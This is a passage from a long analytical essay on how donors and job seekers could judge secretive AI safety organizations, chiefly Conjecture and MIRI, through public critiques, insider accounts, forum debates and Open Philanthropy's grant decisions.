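Conjecture's newer agenda, cognitive emulation, was harder to judge because the company withheld the details of its plan. The critique described the project as seeming extremely ambitious, and said outsiders would therefore need to know how Conjecture meant to carry it out. Readers of the public proposal had asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind it, but Conjecture had not answered them. The critique expressed doubt that the plan would work. With so little information available, that doubt was based on the difficulty of the goal, and donors could not use it to judge the quality of the work.

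In its reply, Conjecture complained that the critique did not engage with its current direction. The critics pointed out that little information about it was public. Conjecture was entitled to keep its plan private, but it could not reasonably blame outsiders for failing to assess it.

The critics suggested that Conjecture publish more technical detail unless it had a concrete infohazard in mind, in which case it should show the details to a few trusted safety researchers for evaluation. The commenter who knew the founders from EleutherAI also thought outside review might help, because Conjecture seemed to be attempting a large piece of cognitive science entirely in-house. Conjecture already wanted trusted outsiders to help with decisions about release, and it could have asked them to review the research too.

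If several named researchers had said that they had read the plan and thought it sensible, donors would have had much more evidence than they did. Donors still would not have seen the reviewers' reasons, and experts can disagree, as MIRI's reviewers did. If Conjecture had picked the reviewers, donors would also have wondered how it chose them.

The authors also doubted that the secrecy would last. After his GPT-2 project, Leahy planned to release the full model but held it back until OpenAI released its own. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large language models would help alignment research. A year later Conjecture adopted one of the most restrictive policies at any AI company. The authors said that this policy was not legally binding and that either Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it.

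Some commenters thought it unfair to hold this history against Leahy, since people ought to change their minds when they learn something new. The authors agreed in principle but replied that he had gone from one extreme to the other without any comparable change in the evidence and with little public explanation. This was a reasonable criticism, because Conjecture cited its policy as a reason to trust it. A promise that the leadership can withdraw at any time is weak evidence of how the company will behave once keeping it is against its interests.

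Secrecy inside the company was also a problem. Only Leahy could see every project, so his staff might not know enough to challenge the strategy, or to notice if some of the work was adding to the danger. The critique cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, an American military programme, after protests by employees, who could object only because they knew about the work.

### The allegations from confidential sources

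The authors also reported allegations that Conjecture had described itself differently to different people. An experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. In the comments, Omega added that, according to several sources, Conjecture's pitch to investors focused more on products than its pitch to effective altruism funders did. The critique also alleged that Conjecture had overstated its standing among safety researchers to government officials. The authors gave no further details because their sources had asked for confidentiality.

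Conjecture replied that it could not respond properly because the critique obscured the details of private conversations. Omega had already acknowledged this difficulty in the post. Hobbhahn had heard a different account from current and former employees, who told him that Leahy had been very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Omega stood by its sources but accepted that Leahy might have been more open with some investors than with others, and said it was not accusing him of hiding the alignment work. The remaining disagreement was about what Leahy had emphasized in meetings that neither Hobbhahn nor the readers had attended.

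The claim about officials depended partly on Omega's opinion of the research. When a commenter asked what "experts" meant, Omega explained that it did not put Conjecture on the same level as leading researchers elsewhere, mainly because of the quality of Conjecture's work. Omega based the claim about standing on conversations with many senior researchers. Erik, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought this was the wrong test. He wrote that someone advising a government needs to have thought hard about the problem and to know the range of opinion in the field, and that Leahy, judging by his talks and interviews, did decently on both. A reader could therefore believe everything the sources reported about these meetings and still not agree that Conjecture had misled anyone.

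### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's executives called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They complained that it criticized strategies the company had already abandoned and cited Leahy's publicly admitted mistakes as evidence of bad character. They also claimed that most of the draft came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with about 15 regrantors and one funder's staff, and that using this material breached confidence.

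Conjecture thought a disagreement about strategy lay behind the attack on its reputation. It opposed the development of superintelligence and had criticized effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it believed this had made it unpopular in the San Francisco Bay Area. The authors replied that many people in the community shared such views, and that Conjecture's views had played no part in the critique.

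The executives offered to debate anyone in public and asked the authors to rewrite the post as a set of questions. They also proposed a standing questionnaire about plans and beliefs that every AI organization would answer. Donors would probably have found the questionnaire more useful than a debate, because they could have compared answers across organizations and over time. The authors said they did not have time for a debate. They did not rewrite the post as questions, but they made its tone more neutral and added some favourable remarks about Leahy before publishing it.

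They denied relying on the confidential discussions. By their account, over 90% of the post was based on public information and on "our own views", which they had formed independently by talking to Conjecture and other people in the field. They had removed a reference to one conversation about the original research priorities and some figures about the company's growth plans. They said the allegations about how Conjecture represented itself came from other sources.

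The 90% figure, if believed, is a defense against the accusation of leaking, but it does not show how much of the critique a reader could verify, because it combines published documents with impressions from private conversations. Readers can't check, for example, how confident Conjecture's staff sounded when they talked to the authors.

### The revisions of June 2023

The authors edited the critique for several days as comments came in, and marked each substantial edit with a dated footnote. By 16 June they had listed these changes:

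- They reworded the advice to job seekers. At first they had advised against working at Conjecture, and now they recommended most other safety organizations above it.
- They added a section on the research record of Conjecture's team.
- They rewrote the passage on what standard to hold the research to.
- They gave an example of the stronger corporate governance they wanted, in which control would pass to an independent board once the company's value crossed a threshold.
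- In the section on misrepresentation, they encouraged readers to talk to other people and draw their own conclusions.
- They listed the unanswered questions about cognitive emulation.
- They corrected grammar and wording throughout.

Of these, the authors marked only the change to the job advice as a change in their views or recommendations, but they also changed their verdict on the research. In the first version, they wrote that Conjecture's outputs taken together would "at best" reach the level of a workshop paper. In the revised version, they wrote that the outputs would not reach that level. They described this edit in the list of changes as making the section clearer, so a reader who relied on the list would not have known that the judgment had become slightly harsher.

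The revisions made the critique easier to argue with. The first version said little about why the authors doubted the team, and they admitted in the comments that they should have been more explicit. But none of the listed changes gave readers more evidence for the allegations from confidential sources.

### How long should a funder wait for a hit?

The longest argument in the comments was about whether it was too soon to judge Conjecture fairly by its results. Hobbhahn thought it a mistake to criticize a group doing hits-based research for its early misses. He worried that such criticism would push researchers toward small, safe projects, until alignment became "academia 2.0". Conjecture had also labelled most of its posts as preliminary, and Hobbhahn thought it unfair to measure them against conference papers. He valued early publication because it lets other people find mistakes sooner.

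Hobbhahn suggested looking at the process that produces the results. As he understood it, Conjecture had spent a long time on the polytope project and been unhappy with the speed and quality of the work. It then switched to research sprints of about two weeks, each followed by a preliminary report, and moved on if the results were not promising enough. He agreed that the output so far had not been very impressive, but he counted the change of method in Conjecture's favour, because an inexperienced team will make mistakes and what matters is how it responds to them.

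Rohin Shah, another commenter, asked how funders were supposed to decide on this basis, and whether they would have to fund any random person who claimed to be doing hits-based research. He wanted Hobbhahn to give specific reasons for expecting a future hit from this team. Omega also asked when a group with $10 million and a team of twenty should start to show results. Hobbhahn did not name a threshold.

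An invented example shows why both sides had a point. Suppose a strong team has a 10% chance of a hit on each project and a weak team has a 2% chance, and an observer begins by thinking it equally likely that a group is strong or weak. After one miss, the probability that it is strong falls only to 48%. After ten misses in a row it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.98^{10}} \approx 0.30,$$

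and after twenty it is about 15%. Hobbhahn is right about the first few misses, and Shah and Omega are right that an observer can't go on ignoring them. A secrecy policy delays the verdict, because outsiders will mistake a withheld hit for a miss. If both kinds of team withheld half of their hits, ten projects without a published one would lower the estimate only to about 40%.

Much therefore depends on how many attempts the group has made. In July 2023 the critics calculated that $10 million would pay for about 33 person-years of research at a generous $300,000 each, which they thought was more than enough to test a variety of approaches. But Conjecture had not spent all its money on the research they were judging, and the critics themselves estimated that a third of its staff worked on products. Hobbhahn understood that only about eight people had worked on the public research, not all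 of them full-time. Even if all eight had worked on nothing else from March to November 2022, when the first agenda ended, they would have put in five or six person-years, about a sixth of the critics' figure.

This makes the thin output reflect less badly on the researchers, but it does not help the company much. A donor or investor pays for the whole organization, so if only a small part of it produces public research, that also matters in deciding whether to give more. Omega applied similar reasoning to failed projects. When Hobbhahn said that three people had done some of Conjecture's best work in two weeks, Omega replied that the cost of the misses had to count as well.

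Hobbhahn was referring to two short projects. One broke a network's weights down into simpler components, and the other tried to separate features that a network stores on top of one another. He knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of them. Omega said this was useful and improved its opinion, and asked whether those researchers had produced anything it could review. This was probably the most productive exchange in the discussion, because Hobbhahn had named a result and an effect that somebody could look into. The earlier argument had been about what kind of research deserves patience.

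The authors did not object to hits-based research, but they wanted others to be able to learn from its failures, for instance through a rigorous demonstration that an approach was a dead end. They thought Conjecture's posts were usually too vague for this. They also argued that giving researchers more time means funding fewer of them. Funders often support an independent researcher for a year and renew only if the results are strong. Some of those they drop might have succeeded in a second year, but it does not follow that funders should support half as many people for twice as long.

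### The comparisons with Redwood and ARC

The authors compared Conjecture with similar groups, which gave them a more practical standard than a fixed deadline. Redwood was a good comparison because it had received similar funding and had also hired mostly people without research experience in machine learning. The authors criticized Redwood's cost-effectiveness but still thought it had done clearly better work than Conjecture. Hobbhahn also rated Redwood's method for testing explanations as more influential than Conjecture's short projects, though he pointed out that it had taken far more than three people and two weeks.

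ARC is a harder case. Hobbhahn observed that a cynic could ask what ARC's theory group had achieved apart from describing some problems well. He still believed in the group because he thought its process made sense. The authors replied that it had only three members. They said they would be disappointed if a group ten times the size had spent nearly $10 million and produced so little. Hobbhahn thought two to four times the size was a fairer comparison, because so few of Conjecture's staff had worked on its public research.

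The authors also admired ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, which sets out the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows. They called it clearer and deeper than the simulators post. A reader of their series disagreed and thought the report had left most people more confused.

The authors relied heavily on Christiano's earlier work, though, to explain their confidence in ARC. They said that even if Conjecture copied all of ARC's research process, they would still be much more excited about ARC, person for person. They were willing to give a small group time because of who led it, which is close to what Hobbhahn was asking for on Conjecture's behalf. He and the authors disagreed partly about what should earn a group that patience. The authors looked at what its leaders had done before, while Hobbhahn gave weight to how they had reacted to disappointment.

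### What anonymity added and what it cost

The authors wrote that they would have preferred to sign their names but thought it would be professionally unwise. They said anonymity protected them from retaliation but also meant they got no credit for the work. Alignment research was a small field, and a critic might later need a job or a grant from someone who disliked the criticism. Conjecture was also the legal and financial host for the London activities of two training programmes, MATS and ARENA, and the authors feared that people who hoped to take part would hesitate to criticize it.

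The comments partly supported this account. One critic had considered writing a post about Conjecture and knew somebody else with similar feelings. A third person told the authors they had also considered writing one. Several people had evidently held serious concerns without publishing them, though this does not prove they were afraid to.

The authors believed that their criticisms could "stand on their own without appeal to our positions". This is largely true of their criticisms of published research, because a reader can open the simulators post and disagree, but not of the confidential allegations. One commenter observed that the writers, the sources and the policymakers were all anonymous, so readers had almost no way to judge the claim about officials. Readers also could not draw on any trust the authors had earned under their own names. The authors later acknowledged that they often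 could not say when they had seen something themselves, in case it identified them. Readers therefore could not always tell what the authors had witnessed from what others had told them.

Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers in 2016 were also anonymous to the public, but a named funder had chosen them, knew their qualifications, could check for conflicts of interest, and put its own reputation behind the result. The experienced researchers who read Omega's draft could have given it similar backing by commenting under their own names. Omega invited them to, and reported that a handful of unnamed reviewers had not disagreed with its view of Conjecture's standing, which is a much weaker endorsement than a signed comment.

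Anonymity did the most harm to the critique's comparisons between organizations. Omega, as its anonymous authors called themselves, warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. One of them worked in technical safety and may have worked for, or hoped to work for, one of the groups they praised. When Hobbhahn defended Conjecture, readers could take into account that he had just founded a lab that might one day need the same patience from funders, but they could not do the same for Omega.

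Some readers also objected that the authors were looking for faults instead of evaluating the company evenly. Omega replied in the comments that organizations already advertise their strengths, so critics should supply the rest. Another commenter preferred that the authors give each point the weight they thought it deserved, which is the better policy for a reader who sees only the critique. A critic who mostly reports failures is selecting evidence, as a secretive group does when it publishes only its successes, and a reader can't get a balanced picture just by averaging the two.

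Shah argued for leniency toward critics because an organization has every incentive to recommend itself and to correct its critics' errors, while hardly anyone gains by warning people away. He concluded that a public warning should need less proof than a public recommendation, which in practice needs almost none. Hobbhahn, who had wanted a very high standard for warnings, came to agree that it should at least be no higher than for recommendations, though he would still have worded the critique differently. But Shah's argument assumes that the organization can correct the errors. Conjecture could correct a misreading of the simulators post, but not an error about a meeting that the critics would not identify.

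The votes on the two forums were also largely inconclusive. At one count, the critique had a score of 113 from 80 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum and only 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong. Readers could only vote on the whole post, including both the research verdict and the allegations, and the authors wished that people could vote on each claim separately.

Many commenters on the critique used their own names or had inside knowledge of the company, and they gave readers evidence that the anonymous authors could not. One critic who had been thinking of writing a post left a long comment and no longer saw a need for the post.

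## What insiders reported and what job candidates could learn

Job candidates could learn things about a secretive organization that most donors could not. They met the researchers, argued with them, and sometimes worked beside them for a summer, although the organization chose whom to let in.

### Workshops, fellowships and internships

MIRI was trying to hire quickly when it announced its nondisclosure policy in 2018. It wanted ten new research staff by the end of 2019, and the announcement was also a recruiting pitch. MIRI invited programmers to talk to its staff, come to a 4.5-day workshop, or apply for a summer fellowship, an internship or a job.

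MIRI ran the workshops, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. MIRI paid everyone's expenses. Participants discussed the dangers of AI and heard about the work of MIRI and other safety groups. Over several days, a candidate could see whether MIRI's people argued carefully and understood their critics. Donors who only read the papers had much less evidence about this.

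MIRI also used these workshops to recruit, and it admitted only people whom Buck Shlegeris, one of its researchers, thought were probably good enough for it to hire. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in November 2019, Shlegeris said he also taught at the workshops and did most of the technical interviews for engineering jobs. He spent half his time on this work and the other half on research, most of it undisclosed. A candidate's main guide to MIRI could therefore be the person assessing and recruiting them. Many employers work this way, but a candidate should expect to hear the case for joining more often than the case against.

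MIRI held eight workshops in 2018. According to MIRI, one participant joined full-time, four became interns, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to other safety organizations. These figures show that MIRI could interest capable programmers, but they are weak evidence about its research, which the programmers had mostly not seen.

An internship gave candidates a much longer look. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018 for about two and a half months each, wanted to hire three of them, and made formal offers to two. Its summer fellowship lasted two and a half weeks and attracted over 170 applicants for 30 places, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before. However, MIRI described both programmes as a better option for mathematicians interested in Agent Foundations than for programmers interested in the new research, so many participants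 probably got a closer look at the part of MIRI's work that outsiders already knew best.

MIRI said that people who weren't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory, its published theory of rational choice, probably wouldn't be excited by its undisclosed research either. This helps candidates decide whether they would enjoy the job, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the research was succeeding, since a candidate might find the work fascinating and still spend three years on a dead end.

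Some outsiders tried to judge the new research from MIRI's one-line descriptions. When Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, one commenter wondered what an alternative to gradient descent would look like. The commenter argued that any model that can recognize cats or evaluate Go positions will be complicated, and that a different kind of model is unlikely to change that. MIRI may have had a good answer that it was not publishing.

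Secrecy also affected people who were years away from applying. Another commenter pointed out that a student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its current work, partly to find out whether they had the ability to do it. Students who had read it would arrive after years of thinking along the right lines. The commenter suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe. A reader who planned to write a dissertation on a related topic thought the policy might be beneficial but dreaded duplicating MIRI's hidden results.

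MIRI added that many people who came to find its views compelling had first thought them silly or wrong, and had changed their minds through months or years of exposure. It encouraged readers to seek out this exposure if they thought such a change would happen because MIRI was right and "not because we all got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". MIRI was candid about this risk, but a job candidate was no better able than a funder to tell which explanation was correct.

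### MIRI's predictions about its own progress

Insiders can make their reports easier to check by writing down beforehand what they expect to achieve. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on Agent Foundations, did this for 2018. He predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest. At the end of the year he scored the published work against his predictions.

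| Area | Predicted | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models (forming beliefs about a world one is part of) | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (handing work to a more capable successor) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (keeping a system's parts from working against each other) | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short in three areas and exceeded expectations in none. MIRI said that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected when he made the predictions, and that the scores were not a good measure of its overall progress. This is plausible, because any result MIRI withheld would have lowered the published score. But readers could not tell how much of the shortfall came from withholding and how much from slow research.

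MIRI then stopped making these predictions because, it said, it could not easily forecast what it would disclose in 2019. It could have kept predicting its total progress and shown the results to a trusted outsider, who could have reported how accurate the predictions were without describing the research. MIRI reported only that progress on the new, mostly hidden research directions had been steady, significant and in line with its high expectations, though considerably slower than it would have liked.

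### What two MIRI researchers said in 2019

Evan Hubinger had interned at MIRI and co-authored one of its main papers on subsystem alignment, so he knew the institute better than most recruits. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger (2019) said he was joining because he thought MIRI would be the easiest and most convenient place to continue his research, and that the decision reflected no substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. His explanation ruled out the inference that MIRI's hidden work had impressed him, which outsiders may draw when a capable researcher joins a secretive group.

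Hubinger also planned to continue his earlier research at MIRI rather than work on its agenda. He had just finished an internship with Christiano at OpenAI and wanted to keep studying a problem in Christiano's approach, which is how to make sure that a trained system adopts the goal its developers trained it for. He told MIRI he needed to share his work to collaborate with other researchers, and MIRI agreed that his research would be public by default. Outsiders could therefore still judge his research by reading it, but they could learn almost nothing from his arrival about the research MIRI withheld. His arrival does show that MIRI was willing to hire someone whose approach differed from its own.

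On the Alignment Forum copy of *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a member of the LessWrong team welcomed the author's decision to keep publishing. He had advised a friend looking for alignment jobs, "Do not accept secrets lightly", because people who do can no longer tell outsiders the true reasons for their beliefs. He was not saying that nobody should work at MIRI, but he thought the secrecy made taking part in public discussion more trouble than it was worth for almost everyone.

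His point also explains why insider testimony is frustrating to use. Suppose a researcher sees an impressive private result and becomes more optimistic about MIRI. The researcher can report the optimism but not the result, so listeners can't check the result for flaws. At best, they can ask how good the researcher's judgment has been on other matters.

Shlegeris gave candidates some material for judging MIRI. He warned that there were many questions about his research he could not answer, but he could speak freely about MIRI's published decision theory. One questioner was troubled that academic experts seemed sceptical of it. The disagreement is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem. An open box holds a small sum, and a very reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box beside it only if it expected you to take the closed box alone. Under causal decision theory, a leading academic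 view, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already inside. Under MIRI's theory, you should take only the closed box, because people who reason that way end up richer.

Shlegeris said he had read and understood two philosophers' criticisms of MIRI's theory, found them unpersuasive, and thought the critics had missed some of the theory's motivation. He accepted that one critic was probably right that MIRI had neglected earlier philosophical work. He also said that disagreeing with the most obvious class of experts was always tricky, and asked readers what they thought of his answer.

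A commenter sympathetic to causal decision theory then offered the explanation that philosophers mostly want to know what makes a decision rational, while AI safety researchers want to know what procedure to build into a machine. The commenter leaned toward the causal view on the philosophers' question but still would not build a machine that consistently followed it, because the machine would take both boxes and do badly. Someone on MIRI's side argued at length that the two questions were not so different.

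A candidate who read this exchange could see how a MIRI researcher handled informed criticism. Admitting a fair point against one's own side is a good sign in a partisan dispute like this one. But the exchange is evidence about Shlegeris's judgment and a published theory, and his critics could help readers evaluate his answer only because they had all read the same paper.

### Taylor's account of secrecy between colleagues

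Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper on delays that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had criticized, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Her *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) says that MIRI became very secretive about its research in 2017, as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. MIRI had not yet announced its policy. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about the projects.

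By her account, researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. If this is accurate, an ordinary MIRI researcher at that time, however honest, could not have vouched for much of the institute's work. The projects would also have lost informal criticism from colleagues who overheard something and questioned it.

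Taylor's description is hard to reconcile with MIRI's announcement the following year, in which Soares listed easier sharing between colleagues as a benefit of the new policy. The practice may have changed after she left, or researchers may have shared freely within a project but not between projects. A candidate in 2019 would have had good reason to ask which explanation was right.

She gave one example of secrecy that readers could partly check. People discouraged her from publishing a post that estimated when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought discussing it openly would make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasting work elsewhere and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. The example is weak evidence about whether MIRI was right to withhold its research, since a forecast is not a technical result. But it suggests that caution at MIRI sometimes extended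 to things most readers would consider harmless.

Taylor said she did some of her best research at MIRI, including her work on logical induction, and that for a time she found it great fun. In a later comment she wrote that MIRI had published far fewer good papers since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She acknowledged that she might be disillusioned and overestimating the change. She had learned almost nothing about the secret projects while she was there, so her low opinion of them must come mostly from what she knew of the people and the working conditions.

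Her suspicion about how MIRI chose its staff matters more for judging testimony. Looking back, she thought MIRI probably would not have hired her if she had been someone who trusted her own judgment over an organization's. One former employee's account can't establish this, and MIRI had hired at least one researcher, Hubinger, who openly kept his own agenda. But if an employer prefers people who already accept its views, agreement among its staff is weaker evidence that those views are right.

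Most of Taylor's post was not about research. She described mental health crises in and around MIRI and CFAR, including her own in late 2017, and compared both places with Leverage Research, whose former member Zoe Curzi had recently written about psychological harm there. Readers strongly disputed this part. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor reported that the blogger Scott Alexander had accused her of leaving out important information and had attributed her problems to the influence of one of her collaborators. Her post had more than 200 points before his comment and later fell to 61, while his comment reached 382.

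Other replies were milder. Someone writing as her former employer believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. A commenter who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR was very confident that the harm at Leverage was more widespread and of a different kind, but added that several people had legitimate grievances against MIRI and CFAR.

These disputes are about how damaging MIRI was as a place to work and who was responsible. Her report that researchers were not to ask about each other's projects is a much narrower claim, and she was well placed to make it. A reader can accept it without accepting her explanation of her illness. But candidates deciding in 2018 or 2019 whether to join could not have read it. She said she mostly kept quiet until 2021 because she was afraid, although nobody had pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement when she left.

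### What Conjecture's staff could vouch for

Conjecture's written policy was stricter than the practice Taylor described, because it gave only Leahy access to every project. An employee could honestly tell a candidate that their project was going well while knowing nothing about another. Five employees who praised the research might all be describing the same two projects.

Leahy could vouch for the whole company, but as its founder and chief executive he had the strongest reason to speak well of it. Omega was unsure how serious a problem this internal secrecy was in practice. A candidate could get some idea by asking each employee how much of the company's research they had seen. Someone who said they had seen most of it would be a far more useful witness than someone who knew one project, and a refusal to answer would suggest that the secrecy policy was in force.

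Departures are sometimes more informative than testimony, because leaving a job means giving something up. The janus authors, whose simulators post was probably Conjecture's best-liked research, left in late 2022. After the company moved to cognitive emulation, many of its researchers who studied the inner workings of neural networks left too. One was Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the polytope post and was the lead author of a post on sparse autoencoders, one of the two short projects Hobbhahn had praised.

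The departures are poor evidence about cognitive emulation. Omega did not report the researchers' reasons for leaving. Those who joined to study neural networks had an obvious reason to leave when the company stopped focusing on that work, even if they thought the new plan was a good one. Because the company was divided into separate projects, some of them may also not have seen enough of the new plan to have an informed opinion of it.

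Insiders' accounts are better evidence than published work about what a new employee would find. A candidate who admired Conjecture's 2022 posts on simulators and sparse autoencoders and applied in the middle of 2023 would not have worked with the people who wrote them, because part of the team had left by then.

### Should candidates have avoided Conjecture?

Omega's revised advice to job seekers was to prefer most other AI safety organizations to Conjecture. Besides doubting the research and Leahy, the authors said Conjecture's leaders were relatively inexperienced and had grown the company so fast that they had little time to train anyone. The authors considered mentorship one of the most important influences on a researcher's development, and thought people would learn more as research assistants, doctoral students, or engineers on applied machine learning teams at large technology companies.

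They also guessed that most people who could get an offer from Conjecture could get one elsewhere. They listed as alternatives the nonprofits Redwood, CAIS and FAR, the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and several academics. They felt ambivalent about the choice for somebody whose only good options were Conjecture and independent research, because they thought independent research suited few people.

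When the authors revised their advice, they added that someone might reasonably take the job if they were excited by cognitive emulation, able to work with little guidance, and confident of resisting any pressure to work on making AI more powerful. This improved the advice because candidates could compare that description with their own situation.

Hobbhahn, who had defended Conjecture's research in the comments, doubted that outsiders could judge how much people learned there, because much of the work was private and engineering skills are hard to see from outside. He wondered why the authors had not asked the employees. He then asked some current and former staff himself, who said they expected Conjecture to be better preparation for a career in alignment than, for example, a non-alignment team at Google.

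These people knew what the mentorship was like, while Omega could only infer it from the leaders' careers. But they had also chosen to work at Conjecture, and few people like to conclude that they chose badly. Hobbhahn did not say who they were, how many there were, or how many had already left. The two sides were also answering slightly different questions. Senior engineers at Google may well teach somebody more about machine learning, while a small alignment company may teach them more about alignment. A candidate who lacked basic engineering skills would have had good reason to follow Omega, and one who already had them might have learned more from Hobbhahn's contacts.

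Hobbhahn at first wanted very strong evidence before anyone publicly warned people off an employer. He worried that inexperienced readers might decide not to apply just because one author was an established researcher, without looking into it further. Another commenter asked why the authors shouldn't say there were better places to work if they thought this more likely than not, since they had given their reasons and readers could judge them.

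Shah replied that he had privately advised individuals against particular organizations on less evidence than Omega had collected. He thought this was common, and gave the example of the many people who tell others, without qualification, not to go into academia. He then asked Hobbhahn to imagine someone publicly recommending Conjecture as a great place doing great work, without giving any details. Nobody, he said, would accuse that person of using their power irresponsibly. Ideally, Shah wanted people to demand more evidence for recommendations.

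Hobbhahn changed his mind and accepted that Omega's warning had been appropriate, but he kept two reservations. He thought both kinds of advice should come with conditions wherever these would matter to the reader. He also thought that people who end a long investigation with a warning should word it carefully, because it carries more weight than a passing remark.

Shah was right about the candidates Omega mainly had in mind. Someone with three good offers loses little if a mistaken warning leads them to reject one, but a mistaken recommendation could leave them in the wrong job for a year or more. A mistaken warning could hurt Conjecture much more, since the same post might discourage dozens of applicants. Among candidates, it would most hurt those who believed in cognitive emulation, because few other places were working on it. Hobbhahn had made this point in his objections, and Omega listed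 it as the first exception in the revised advice.

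## Trust in people and in other funders

Funders, like job candidates, had to decide how far to rely on other people's recommendations. If a group would not show its research, a funder could still make a trust-based grant, deciding mainly on its confidence in the people who worked there or in others' judgment of them.

Choosing a group on trust is different from trust-based philanthropy, a movement that asks foundations to give unrestricted money with little paperwork. The movement concerns how foundations treat groups they have already chosen. A foundation could study a charity for a year and then give it unrestricted money, or choose one on a friend's word and demand monthly reports. MIRI's large grants were for "general support", so MIRI could spend them as it liked, but that does not explain why the funders chose MIRI.

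Funders can also trust people to different degrees. Open Philanthropy once tried giving one person a discretionary fund while asking outside investigators to recommend grants, which its own decision-makers discussed in detail as part of their standard process. That discussion gives someone else a chance to catch an outside investigator's mistake before the money goes out. Nobody checks the decisions of the person with the fund in this way, or those of most regrantors, who make grants from a budget on their own judgment.

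### Open Philanthropy's renewals

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI two to three years later without a stronger case for the research. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years and listed what would probably persuade it to renew: a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case that MIRI's research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Open Philanthropy made a three-year grant to MIRI in October 2017, before the two years were up. By the end of 2018 MIRI was keeping most of its new results private.

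MIRI's grants grew anyway. MIRI (2019) announced a two-year award of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy and $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on risks to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November, bringing its award to $2,652,500. In 2020 it gave MIRI another $7,703,750 over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then. Together with money still due from the 2019 award, this came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI put at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, compared with the share of about half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017.

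Open Philanthropy explained the two grants briefly. In 2019 it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and that the combined judgments of a committee had set the final figure. It used almost the same words in 2020. Neither time did it discuss the nondisclosure policy or say which of its 2016 conditions MIRI had met. The enthusiastic review of logical induction in 2017 may have counted as the stronger case. The last condition was also so broad that a funder who already liked MIRI could probably have found something to satisfy it.

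### How the committee worked

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the body that set these amounts. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and Open Philanthropy counted MIRI as part of the effective altruism community. The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organizations. Members read materials the organizations submitted and met to discuss them, including how much more money each group could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among several grantees, and could vote to save some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the grant amounts.

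It chose averaging over a majority vote or a consensus in order to leave room for individual judgment. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose five members are dividing $20 million. Four of them would give a certain group $2 million each, and the fifth would give it $12 million. The group gets

$$\frac{4 \times 2 + 12}{5} = 4$$

million dollars, twice what most of the committee wanted. This suits hits-based research, but the public sees only the $4 million, and would see the same figure if all five members had moderately liked the group.

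The size of a grant also depended on the committee's budget and on the other groups competing for it, so the committee had not necessarily become three times as confident in MIRI when its 2020 grant was almost three times as large as its 2019 grant. The committee may have had more money to divide. MIRI's expected budget had also grown, from about $4.8 million for 2019 to an average of about $7.3 million a year for the next two years, if MIRI's 60% figure is right.

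When Open Philanthropy described the materials that committee members reviewed, it did not say whether they included any of MIRI's undisclosed research. Some members may have seen this research or heard about it from people at MIRI, but small donors had no good reason to assume so. Larks had looked for an arrangement in which a large donor read the secret work and vouched for it, and neither grant was a public endorsement of that kind.

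Open Philanthropy warned against reading too much into its grants. It had set up the committee partly because it struggled to understand these grantees well enough to oversee them, given how much of their funding it provided. It admitted that it was vetting them less thoroughly than it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. Adding people made the decisions less dependent on one officer's opinion, but Open Philanthropy still described the members as a small set of "close-in people". It discontinued the committee in February 2022 and handed the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

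### The Long-Term Future Fund's reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI far less money but explained some of its reasons in more detail. Individual donors pay into the fund, and its managers recommend grants. In 2018 the manager was Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI two years earlier. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists a $488,994 grant to MIRI among his recommendations. A small donor might have counted this as a second funder's opinion of MIRI, even though much of that opinion came from the same person.

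Some of MIRI's other support was even harder to interpret. MIRI (2018) reported Beckstead's grant and a $1.02 million donation from an anonymous Ethereum investor in Canada, and mentioned a $1.01 million donation from a different anonymous Ethereum investor the year before. Readers could not tell how much either investor knew about the research, so the gifts showed little except that MIRI had wealthy supporters.

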